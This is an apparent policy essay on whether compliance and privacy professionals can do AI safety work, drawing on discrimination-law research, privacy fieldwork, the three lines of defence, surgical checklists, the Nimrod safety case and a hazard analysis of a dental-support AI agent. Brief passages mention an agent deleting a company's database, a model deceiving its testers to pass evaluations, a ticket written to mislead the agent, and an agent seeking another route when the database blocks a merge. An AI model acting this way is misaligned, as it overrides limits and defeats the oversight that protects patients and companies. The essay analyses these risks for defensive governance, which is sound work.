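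Since the Act was not yet in force, respondents were predicting their own future performance, and nobody has checked the predictions against what happened. Even if every confident respondent was right, their companies would comply with the AI Act but would not necessarily be safe. The Act puts its heaviest duties on certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside them. A company like PocketOS could therefore comply in full and still lose its database. Compliance is more closely tied to safety for frontier developers, because the Act requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Even there, a privacy officer's confidence depends on test results that somebody else has to produce and interpret.

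### Selected leaders and an active regulator

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed the best people they could find because, they say, others look to the field's leaders for good practice. They acknowledge that the results do not describe companies in general. Their selection is still reasonable for judging whether compliance staff can do the work, since a few good examples are enough to show that something is possible. It also cannot easily explain the differences between countries, because the researchers looked for leaders in all of them and found strong privacy offices mainly in two.

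The defence is weaker as a guide to what an ordinary company should expect. An office with 20 specialists and 300 helpers is far larger than the median privacy team of five in ISACA's survey. The researchers also acknowledge that their method favours well-connected people, so their interviewees could be expected to value professional networks. They thank Hughes and the IAPP for help with the European research, and if that help included introductions, the interviewees may have been unusually attached to the association. Even a powerful officer may have limited influence on the engineers. Waldman (2017) argues in *Designing Without Privacy* that chief privacy officers alone cannot make privacy part of a company's routine.

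The other serious objection is that privacy officers had the backing of an active regulator. They could tell a reluctant executive that the FTC might open a case, and laws in 45 US states forced companies to disclose data breaches, so failures became news. AI safety staff often can't make such a threat. If an agent deletes a company's own files, the public may never find out unless the founder chooses to write about it, as PocketOS's founder did.

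Advocates of professionalisation reply that staff have to come first. Hughes told Tech Brew in 2023 that laws and risk frameworks mean nothing without people inside organisations to carry them out, and the IAPP argues that waiting for new laws before training anyone would delay protection. The FTC's history is also somewhat encouraging, because it used its existing consumer protection powers to become a privacy regulator without a general privacy law. An agency could do something similar for AI.

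But Bamberger and Mulligan's findings mostly support the objection. The German officers had legal protection for years before fines and bad publicity gave them real influence. The researchers also doubt that companies will pursue aims that conflict with profit unless they face strong outside groups or a real risk of being sued. Training thousands of AI governance professionals early would give companies suitable people when pressure came. Until then, many of those people would have to persuade executives to delay profitable products without being able to point to any consequence of refusing.

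## The case that compliance turns safety into paperwork

Sceptics doubt that outside pressure alone would fix this. A company can respond to a new law by writing policies, appointing officers and completing forms, and courts and regulators may accept these as proof that it has obeyed. The company then has little reason to do more, and its compliance staff could work hard and honestly without making anyone safer. Most of the evidence concerns workplace discrimination and privacy, and applying it to AI safety involves a good deal of prediction.

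### How employers shaped discrimination law

The theory behind this view comes from Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Working Law* (2016), she tries to explain why women and minorities remain underrepresented at work even though virtually all American companies have adopted antidiscrimination policies since the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She argues that employers gradually came to decide what the law meant. She calls this "legal endogeneity" because the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it regulates.

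It starts with a vague law. Title VII of the Act bans discrimination at work, but the law professor Ari Waldman (2020) points out in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that it defines neither discrimination nor "equal employment opportunity", and does not specify how courts should recognise a violation. Employers in 1970 knew they had to do something, but could not find out from the law what it required.

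Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) traced the spread of formal grievance procedures for nonunion employees. The pressure to adopt them was strongest on large employers, those close to the public sector and those with a separate personnel department. Companies also wrote antidiscrimination policies and opened equal opportunity offices. Some of these offices did useful work, but a company could just as easily have a diversity officer with no power or a review board that rejected every complaint, and outsiders would see little difference.

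Personnel managers and lawyers then settled what counted as compliance. They shared their procedures with colleagues at other firms, and lawyers assured clients that having such procedures would protect them in court. *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, an article on grievance procedures, calls these solutions "rational myths", stories, modeled on the legal system, about the right way to respond to a law. A grievance procedure has a complaint, a hearing and a decision, so it seems fair in the way a court does. The professionals also changed the aim. Many saw their task as reducing the risk of a lawsuit, and management writing on "diversity" came to include differences in dress and communication style alongside race and sex.

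Judges at first only mentioned employers' policies and procedures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually some took their mere existence as sufficient evidence that the employer had not discriminated. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives the example of a harassment case, *Leopold v. Baccarat*. The company's policy told the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and gave her no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged that she would have had to report to her alleged harasser, but still ruled for the employer, saying "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do".

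To find out how often this happened, the researchers took a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had treated a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it worked. In the district courts, the share of opinions that did this rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. For each policy or procedure that a judge accepted in this way, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, nearly as large a drop as when the judge had examined one and found it adequate.

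Written opinions cannot show what judges were thinking, and some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the link, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it held even in rulings where the law forbade judges to draw inferences against the employee. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of the same sample, found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when the ruling depended on something judges could not observe, such as an employer's intentions.

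### Waldman's fieldwork in privacy

Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. He attended industry conferences between 2017 and 2019, including one run by the IAPP, and interviewed privacy staff, lawyers and people at companies that sell compliance software. He also watched product demonstrations and webinars, and drew on twenty months of earlier interviews with privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers. For his later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), he watched staff inside three unnamed companies design products and write privacy policies, according to a review of the book.

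Much of what Waldman found depends on whose risk a company considers. The GDPR is about risks to the people whose data a company holds. The privacy professionals and lawyers he asked about this all knew that, but one said that many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and reputational damage. A team worried about its customers might use an impact assessment to decide whether to abandon a product, while a team worried about fines might complete the same form to have something to show an investigator. Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals Waldman interviewed agreed with an executive who told him "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

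Engineers noticed the effect too. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead", and added that the privacy team had never stopped the engineers from doing their work.

Outside checks can have the same weakness. After a privacy case, the FTC required Google to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme roughly every two years. Waldman read a redacted copy of the first report, which covers October 2011 to April 2012. It concludes that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cites Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. The redacted passages may have contained better evidence. But Waldman found a similar problem at Facebook, which by his account routinely lied to the FTC in assessments under a 2011 order. Facebook's 2019 settlement still allowed assessors to rely entirely on documents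 the company gave them.

Software companies helped spread the approach. The IAPP's directory of privacy technology vendors grew from 51 entries in 2017 to 192 in 2018. One vendor sold a "GDPR Accelerator", and others promised to cut the time and cost of preparing for an audit. Such tools can be useful, since companies have to keep records. But Waldman worries that a company that relies on them will narrow privacy to whatever fits into the software.

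The website privacy policy may be his best example, because it has gone through most of Edelman's steps. Companies first published these policies voluntarily to stave off regulation, and legislators then made them compulsory. In one set of surveys, more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share their information, although the policy may say it does. Waldman (2022) later argued that people have come to see internal procedures as the normal, commonsense form of privacy law.

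Waldman acknowledges that employees at many companies take their privacy procedures seriously, and that it was still too early to tell how far courts would defer to those procedures. A former chief privacy officer told him why even committed staff hold back: "We really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses". Executives may stop consulting an officer who refuses too often.

### Why a company might settle for records

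Legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec observes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that US law in many fields, from pollution to health care, reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it has an "effective" compliance structure. She found little evidence that these structures deter misconduct, and a growing body of evidence that they do not. In her view, they may largely be window-dressing. She also warns that businesses and compliance professionals often fill the gaps that laws leave, and that they have the most to gain from a convenient reading.

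This makes sense if courts find it hard to tell a good programme from a bad one, because a company that can get the same legal protection from either will be tempted to buy the cheaper one. But Krawiec was writing more than twenty years ago, and about prohibited conduct inside firms. An AI system can do serious harm without anyone breaking a rule, so her evidence covers only part of the problem.

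*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offers a different explanation, which holds even if nobody is trying to save money. The book is about the spread of auditing through British public life, including hospitals and universities. An auditor with a few days cannot judge a university's teaching directly. It is much easier to check whether the university has a system for monitoring its teaching and keeps records of using it. The university then puts its effort into the system and the records, because the auditor will look at those. Work that leaves no record, such as a long conversation with a struggling student, may suffer.

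The same could happen to AI safety work. An engineer who spends a week trying and failing to make an agent misbehave has learned something useful but may have little to document, so a colleague who completes ten assessments that week looks more productive.

### The four steps applied to AI

Suppose a company buys a coding agent. Its AI policy requires agents to have only appropriate access to data. Nobody checks what the agent's access token allows it to do, but an engineer completes an assessment and ticks a box to confirm that its access is appropriate. An auditor sees that the assessment is complete and signed, and the company gets its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. When the agent later deletes a customer's records, the company shows a court the policy, the assessment and the certificate, all of which are genuine.

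Vague laws like the one in this story already exist. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but sets no threshold. A legislature can also prescribe the paperwork itself, as New York City did when it required bias audits of hiring algorithms.

Many privacy offices have reused their assessments for AI, but the IAPP's surveys do not show how many of the completed forms lack substance. PocketOS is one example of a gap between rules and practice.

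There is only partial evidence for the step in which professionals define compliance. Professionals are clearly helping to define good AI governance through the AIGP and ISO/IEC 42001. Sceptics predict that they will define it as having the right documents. Casovan's skills framework for the IAPP is some evidence against this, because it counts technical work and assurance as part of the field, though employers may not pay for those parts.

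The sceptics' claim that courts and regulators will accept paperwork as evidence of safety is still mostly a prediction. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask whether a compliance programme works in practice, which many of the judges in Edelman's research failed to do. The EU AI Act is a little more deferential, because it presumes that a high-risk system that meets officially recognised European standards also meets the legal requirements those standards cover. That could be reasonable if the standards require good tests. The sceptics' prediction would come true if a court treated an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of reasonable care without asking what the company had tested.

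The danger is probably greater with frontier developers than with deployers. When a deployer's agent deletes the company's own database, the loss is obvious and the company bears much of it. Focusing on risks to the company does less damage there, because the company's interests and safety largely coincide. If a frontier developer's model helps a stranger plan an attack, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and a judge would struggle to determine what the developer could have foreseen. Those are close to the conditions in which Edelman and colleagues found judges most likely to defer. One difference is that outside specialists can repeat some capability evaluations, while nobody could test an employer's intentions.

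### Gaps in the sceptics' evidence

Waldman's interviews show that hollow compliance exists, but not how common it is. He met many of his interviewees at conferences, and his interviews about checklists covered three large technology companies. Krieger and colleagues used a representative sample of judicial opinions. It shows how often judges failed to check how an employer's policy worked in practice, but much less about what they would have found if they had.

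Symbolic structures can also gain substance over time, as the data protection officer's post did in Germany. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that companies do not always cause harm when they rework the law in managerial terms, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Regulators may also have more say in how the law is reworked than Edelman's theory implies. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) describes firms and regulators constructing the meaning of open-ended rules together.

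Krieger and colleagues review research on agreements that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and held the employer accountable for meeting them. These agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. This suggests that paperwork can be effective when it commits a company to a result that somebody will check. A written rule that AI agents must not be able to delete production data, with a test every month, would be more like the hiring goals than the training.

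The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison. Women and minorities remained underrepresented after employers adopted their policies, but they might have done even worse without the policies. Waldman himself accepts that many privacy structures do restrain abusive uses of data. Daniel Solove, who interviewed him for TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, thinks that many privacy programmes are generally good, but that the critique makes points defenders must answer. Baer (2025), in *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World*, holds that compliance curbs corporate misconduct despite notable failures. But defenders need a comparison too, since a company with a large compliance department and few scandals might have been careful anyway.

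Sceptics can reply that an empty programme may be worse than none, because it reassures people. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2013 study that Krieger and colleagues describe, white people and men who read about hypothetical organisations saw those with diversity structures as fair to women and minorities, even when the facts indicated that the organisations had disadvantaged these groups. Diversity programmes are very different from AI safety, but company directors could plausibly react to a certificate in the same way and approve an agent they would otherwise have questioned.

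Several of the privacy officers Waldman spoke to wanted clearer and more specific legal requirements. One said that this would make it possible to tell executives "look, we have to do this". Their request conflicts with Bamberger and Mulligan's finding that vague law went with stronger officers. Vague law may suit officers who have the chief executive's confidence, because they can use the vagueness to ask for a great deal, while other officers need a rule to point to.

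Waldman is wary of rules, however specific, that companies can satisfy by completing a procedure. He would judge managers on the product itself, for example on whether it collects as little data as possible, and give them no credit just for completing an assessment.

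## The case for splitting the work between compliance staff and safety specialists

Judging managers on the product, as Waldman suggests, requires someone who can tell whether the product is safe. Many compliance officers could not do that for an AI model, and the engineers who could may have little interest in deadlines and records. Supporters of a split would therefore have technical staff find hazards and judge how serious they are, compliance staff make sure the company follows its own procedure and records the results, and auditors check both.

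### One model release, three lines

The usual template for splitting the work is the three lines model, which became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, adapted it for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Suppose a frontier developer is preparing to release a model that may be good at finding security flaws in other companies' software. The roles below follow Schuett's allocation, but the release is imaginary.

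| Line | Who | What they do for this release |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research lead and product managers | Own the risk. Test whether the model can help with a cyberattack, judge how bad the results are, and build safeguards such as a filter for harmful requests |
| Second | Risk team, under a chief risk officer | Question the research lead's judgement, and have people who did not build the model repeat the most important tests |
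| Second | Legal and compliance team | Confirm that every test the company promised has taken place, on the version that customers will get, and keep the results and approvals |
| Third | Internal audit | Check the work of the other two lines, hire outside testers to repeat a sample of it, and report to the board |

Internal audit keeps its independence by answering to the board of directors and not to the chief executive.

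Schuett gives the first line, the people building the model, the job of looking for its dangers because they are closest to the risk. But they also want to release the model, so the second line has to be able to disagree with them. A compliance officer can notice that the team tested an earlier version, but will find it much harder to notice that the team tested the right version badly, for example by giving up after a few simple prompts. Schuett cites critics who saw this problem in banks, where second-line staff often lacked the skills to challenge the people taking the risks, and could fail to realise that they saw only what the first line chose to show them.

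A company that puts all its specialists in the first line and only compliance staff in the second would therefore leave its most important judgement unchallenged. Schuett wants technical expertise in the second line, such as knowledge of how to attack a model's safety filters. He advises large companies to give second-line work to their existing risk teams rather than simply handing it to safety or ethics teams, which rarely think of themselves as managing risk. But he found that these risk teams dealt mostly with matters such as lawsuits and reputation, so they would probably have to hire specialists first.

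### The gaps Schuett wants to close

Schuett argues that clearly dividing roles would reveal risks that nobody is managing. A risk can go unmanaged because nobody is responsible for it, because two teams each believe the other is, or because the person responsible lacks the time, information or expertise. He admits that there is no public data on how many AI incidents began with an unmanaged risk of this kind.

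Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, puts more weight on safety practices that look good on paper but fail in use. His example is capability evaluations. A developer may never test for a particular ability, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. The people running the tests often built the model and may play down a worrying result. Most tests also examine what a model does and not why, so a model able to deceive its testers could pass. Auditors could look at how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and, if they had the skills, test the model for deception themselves.

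They could also check whether the company keeps its promises. When Schuett wrote, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed them to pausing if safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Since a pause would be extremely expensive, everyone involved has a reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate.

Another gap is between the executives and the board, because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on the executives for information. In Schuett's scheme, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. An engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire her for raising a concern could also go to the auditors.

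Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although 75% of respondents to a 2015 survey of internal auditors said their organisations followed it. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. One study surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and managers may feel safer simply because an auditor has visited. Schuett also warns that auditors add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that they are useful only if they are good enough to spot bad practice.

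### What ordinary auditors could check

Auditors would not need to be AI specialists for all of this work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides it into audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. An audit of the model checks whether the capability evaluations and filters work. It needs scarce safety specialists, and its findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems checks things like who can access an unreleased model and whether monitoring raises an alarm, and ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills for it. A governance audit looks at who can approve a release and whether concerns reach the board, mainly through interviews and documents.

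People from compliance and audit could therefore do much of the checking, even at a frontier developer, but they would still depend on the specialists. A systems auditor can establish whether the company would notice someone getting past a filter, but not how often people succeed. A governance auditor may find no problems with a company's governance while its technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known security flaws unpatched.

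Another difficulty is that annual audits would miss most major model releases. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. They suggest adding faster, narrower reviews that take six to eight weeks, and favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed.

Outsiders may not get to see much, however. When METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on responses to a detailed set of assumptions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

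Frontier developers in Europe now have a practical reason to settle these questions. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets them choose who does the assessment.

### A separate profession for AI assurance

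Most companies that deploy AI could not staff three separate lines of defence. For example, a privacy team of five that advised on an AI project would also have to challenge it and then audit its own work. These companies could instead pay outsiders for AI assurance, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wants to turn into a profession.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the UK AI assurance market has at least 524 companies and 12,500 employees, but describes the quality of what they sell as unclear. Certificates for individuals exist, but the national accreditation service has not approved any of the organisations that issue them. DSIT thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assurance staff, and a list of the information they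 need from clients. A professional certificate might follow, perhaps for auditors first. DSIT also considered certifying assurance firms' methods, but worried that this would imply a consensus on good practice that does not yet exist.

The department's research on auditors' skills, done with the Alan Turing Institute, gives some support for splitting the work. People who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. The research found that the IAPP's AI governance certificate may provide some of the relevant skills, but that newcomers had no clear route into the field.

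For *Going pro?*, a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees thought the work required technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, and, like Hughes, they doubted that anyone would have deep expertise in everything. They preferred a team of specialists to generalists who knew a little of each. Even a mixed team would have to turn the law into requirements that engineers can use, which McKelvey described as difficult.

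Groves and colleagues found much less agreement on what assurance staff should do. One interviewee said that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a certificate could quickly become outdated. Another complained that a company could meet some requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 by doing "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount. Nearly all interviewees wanted certification or accreditation, but they also said it might not make assurance more effective. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms. Their interviewees are a small group, and many would benefit if AI assurance became a recognised profession, so the study is more reliable on the difficulties of the work than on whether certification would solve them.

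Progress since then has been slow. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced the launch of the planned consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it, and its first-year tasks include the code of ethics and the skills framework. The would-be profession was therefore still working out what its members should know. techUK, which represents technology companies, leads an advisory group for businesses that build, buy and deploy AI. These businesses know the systems well, but Edelman's account of discrimination law is a reason to be cautious about letting them help define good practice.

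### When each group thinks another has checked

The main objection to splitting the work is that it makes it easier for everyone to rely on someone else. Schuett quotes a common version of this criticism: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the release described above, the research lead might expect the risk team to catch any mistakes in her tests. The risk team might rely on the compliance team's record that the tests took place, and the compliance team might assume that somebody technical had read the results. They would all have followed the procedure without anyone properly judging the danger.

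Something like this happened in British banks. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after the scandal over the manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the three lines of defence appeared to have created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities, and in much of the system staff followed processes without using judgement. Senior executives said they had not known about the failings or, if that was implausible, that everyone had been party to the decision.

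The banks' failures do not show that the three lines model caused the harm, because banks also paid staff for short-term profits and could expect taxpayers to rescue them. The commission blamed the failure of the three lines partly on the low status of risk, compliance and audit staff compared with the people who brought in revenue. Clearer roles would help where each group assumes that another has checked a risk, but a compliance officer with little status may know that nobody has dealt with the risk and still lose the argument.

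The commission wanted banks to keep the three lines and make sure they were properly separate, with a named non-executive director personally responsible for protecting the independence of each of the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit. A bank would need the non-executive directors' agreement to dismiss any of the three heads. The commission also wanted every key responsibility in a bank to belong to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work. If the bank failed in that area and the regulator took successful action against it, that person would have to show they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

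Defenders of the model can use the same answer for AI. One executive would be responsible for the release of an AI model, however many teams had worked on it. Schuett likewise advises against dividing ultimate responsibility between several executives. FMSB (2023), a standards body for financial markets, defends the three lines but warns that in-between lines, such as "1.5" or "1B", can dilute responsibility. A company could already name an owner for each release, but under the commission's plan owners would also have faced fines, a ban from the industry or, for recklessness, prison. An AI executive who expects no such penalties has less reason to check that someone has read the test results.

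The commission warned that compliance staff who help develop a product may find it harder to check it independently later. But keeping the lines separate also has a drawback, because early involvement in design was a strength of the leading privacy offices that Bamberger and Mulligan studied. A large company can use different people for advising and checking, but a small team may have to choose between the two.

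The other common reply is that a strong third line would catch whatever the first two missed. Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting* reports that Ian Peters, chief executive of the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, welcomed the commission's report for recognising that internal audit had to be central to reform. A good internal audit department would help with mistaken assumptions, because its job is to find out whether anyone did the check.

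However, the institute's publications suggest this may not be enough. In a paper on internal control failures, the Chartered IIA notes that many of the firms fined had well-resourced internal audit departments. In a briefing for parliamentarians, it adds that in many cases people inside the firms had warned of the weaknesses, sometimes years in advance, and the firms had failed to act. The institute concludes that regulators should expect more of internal audit and require it at more organisations, which would also create work for its members. But if executives ignored those earlier warnings, they might also ignore warnings from better auditors.

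## Whether checklists and impact assessments can find safety risks

Compliance staff mostly look for safety risks with checklists and impact assessments. These work well for problems a company has met before, but it is less clear how well they work for new ones.

Suppose a company sells appointment-booking software to dental practices and receives about 400 support tickets a day. It plans to let an AI agent read each ticket, look up the practice's account and fix the problem in the live system. The agent will be able to edit appointments, merge duplicate patient records and reset passwords.

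A checklist would help with the parts of this launch that the company has done before. Its engineers know to make a backup before any major change and to give each new system its own login, but somebody may forget when busy. A colleague who goes through a written list before the launch will probably notice the omission. The list will not help with a danger its author never thought of. If no item mentions merging two patients' records, the reviewer can tick every box and the agent may still merge them.

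### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence that checklists save lives comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, the surgical team stops to go through the list before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The list also includes steps to improve teamwork.

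The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted its list with three months afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 20%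 in the odds of death, so the checklist may have helped a little, but they rule out anything like the halving in the earlier study.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, and most went home the same day, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. This is probably not the whole explanation, because deaths did not fall significantly among emergency patients either, more than 4% of whom died.

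Many teams may also have completed the list without really using it. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but they supplied those figures themselves. The province did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a programme to introduce the list. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was also compulsory, but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by about three-quarters for patients whose list was complete, and did not fall for the others. But staff may be less likely to finish the list in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger, so the list may explain only part of the difference.

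The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. The hospitals knew that researchers were watching, which may have made staff more careful. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. The Ontario study has the same weakness. Most of the other studies that found large effects combined the list with extensive team training, or used a much longer set of checks that followed the patient from admission to discharge. These explanations could all be true, and the evidence does not show how much each one matters.

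The reported 98% is the most useful warning for the dental software company. A compliance officer could tell the board that teams had completed 98% of their AI assessments, and the directors would still learn very little about whether anyone had thought about the answers.

Surgery is also a fairly easy case for a checklist, because surgeons have performed the same operations many thousands of times and know most of the ways those operations go wrong. When the Harvard School of Public Health announced Haynes's 2009 results, it advised keeping checklists short and extremely simple, and testing them carefully in the real world. Few companies have run enough AI agents for long enough to test a checklist this way.

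### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers responsible for complex machines often write a safety case, a more ambitious document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

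In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned inquiry, the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades. The people who worked on the safety case missed that opportunity because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and they treated the task as paperwork.

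The safety case listed the danger of fire around the hot pipe, but BAE Systems had not properly assessed it and had left it marked "open" and "unclassified". The company had left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and according to Haddon-Cave it deliberately did not tell its customer how many when it handed over the work. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully enough to notice. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without having read the reports.

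A hazard can therefore be on a list without anyone understanding it. The dental software company's risk register might contain the line "agent may change the wrong record, further work needed", with an owner and a date. The entry would look like a success for the compliance team even though nobody had worked out how the mistake could happen or how badly it could hurt a patient.

One crash does not show how often safety cases fail, and official inquiries rarely examine aircraft that land safely. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and easier to understand, and have people inside the organisation write them instead of outside contractors. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", which might encourage their writers to look for danger instead of trying to show there was none.

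### An impact assessment for the support agent

The dental software company's privacy officer has an impact assessment form for personal data, and her office has added a page about AI to it. She interviews the head of support and an engineer, and completes the form in an afternoon.

She finds four problems. The agent would send patients' names and treatment details to the model's supplier, but the supplier's contract covers only test data. The supplier would keep the text of each ticket for longer than necessary. The dental practices, which are legally responsible for their patients' data, do not know that a new supplier will receive it. The agent could also open clinical notes that it rarely needs to resolve a ticket.

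All four are worth finding, and the last matters for safety as well as privacy. Once an engineer removes the agent's access to the clinical notes, the agent cannot leak or alter them, even if it badly misinterprets a ticket.

The page about AI is less useful. One question is whether the agent has appropriate permissions. The engineer answers, correctly, that it has the same permissions as the support staff. But a support worker handles perhaps 40 tickets a day and knows some of the practices, while the agent could repeat one mistake across hundreds of accounts in a night. Another question is whether a human can intervene. The officer writes "yes" because the head of support can switch the agent off, but the agent keeps working after the head of support goes home at six.

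The form also has an open question about what could go wrong for patients. A thoughtful officer could use it to raise the risk of corrupted records, since EU law treats an accidental change to personal data as a possible breach. But people are likely to answer an open question with the kind of problem they have seen before. Privacy officers have mostly seen leaks, so she writes "unauthorised access, low likelihood".

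### A hazard analysis for the same agent

Hazard analysis gives people a procedure for answering that open question. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, developed one well-known version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, explains its four steps.

The dental software company's team first lists the losses it wants to prevent: harm to a patient, the loss of practices' appointment schedules, and an outsider obtaining patient records. The team then describes hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to those losses. One hazard is a patient's record containing someone else's information.

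Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for information. The head of support is above the agent, and the agent is above the database. While drawing the upward arrows, the team notices that the head of support receives only the number of closed tickets and the customers' ratings. She cannot see which records the agent changed.

In the third step, the team takes each command the agent can give and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command that merges two patient records, the results might look like this:

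| How the command could be unsafe | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when it should | A patient keeps two records, and only one of them lists her penicillin allergy |
| The agent gives it when it should not | Twins with the same surname, initial and date of birth end up sharing a record |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent merges two records before the practice has confirmed that they belong to the same person |
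| The command stops too soon or continues too long | A merge stops halfway, and some of the patient's appointments disappear |

Finally, the team works out why each of these might happen. The agent might merge the twins' records because a receptionist mistakenly asked it to. Anyone with a practice login can write a ticket, so someone could also write one to mislead the agent. Or, if the database blocks the merge, the agent might look for another way to close the ticket.

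The team can turn these explanations into requirements. The practice must approve every merge, the system must keep both original records for 30 days, and the agent must not be able to merge more than 20 pairs of records an hour. An engineer can build all three into the database, so they apply even if the agent ignores its instructions.

The two methods produce quite different lists:

| Problem | Impact assessment | Hazard analysis |
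|---|---|---|
| The supplier's contract does not cover patient data | Found | Missed |
| The supplier keeps tickets for too long | Found | Missed |
| The practices do not know about the new supplier | Found | Missed |
| The agent can open clinical notes it does not need | Found | Found |
| The agent merges the records of two patients | Missed | Found |
| A merge stops halfway | Missed | Found |
| Somebody writes a ticket to mislead the agent | Missed | Found |
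| The head of support cannot see what the agent changed | Missed | Found |

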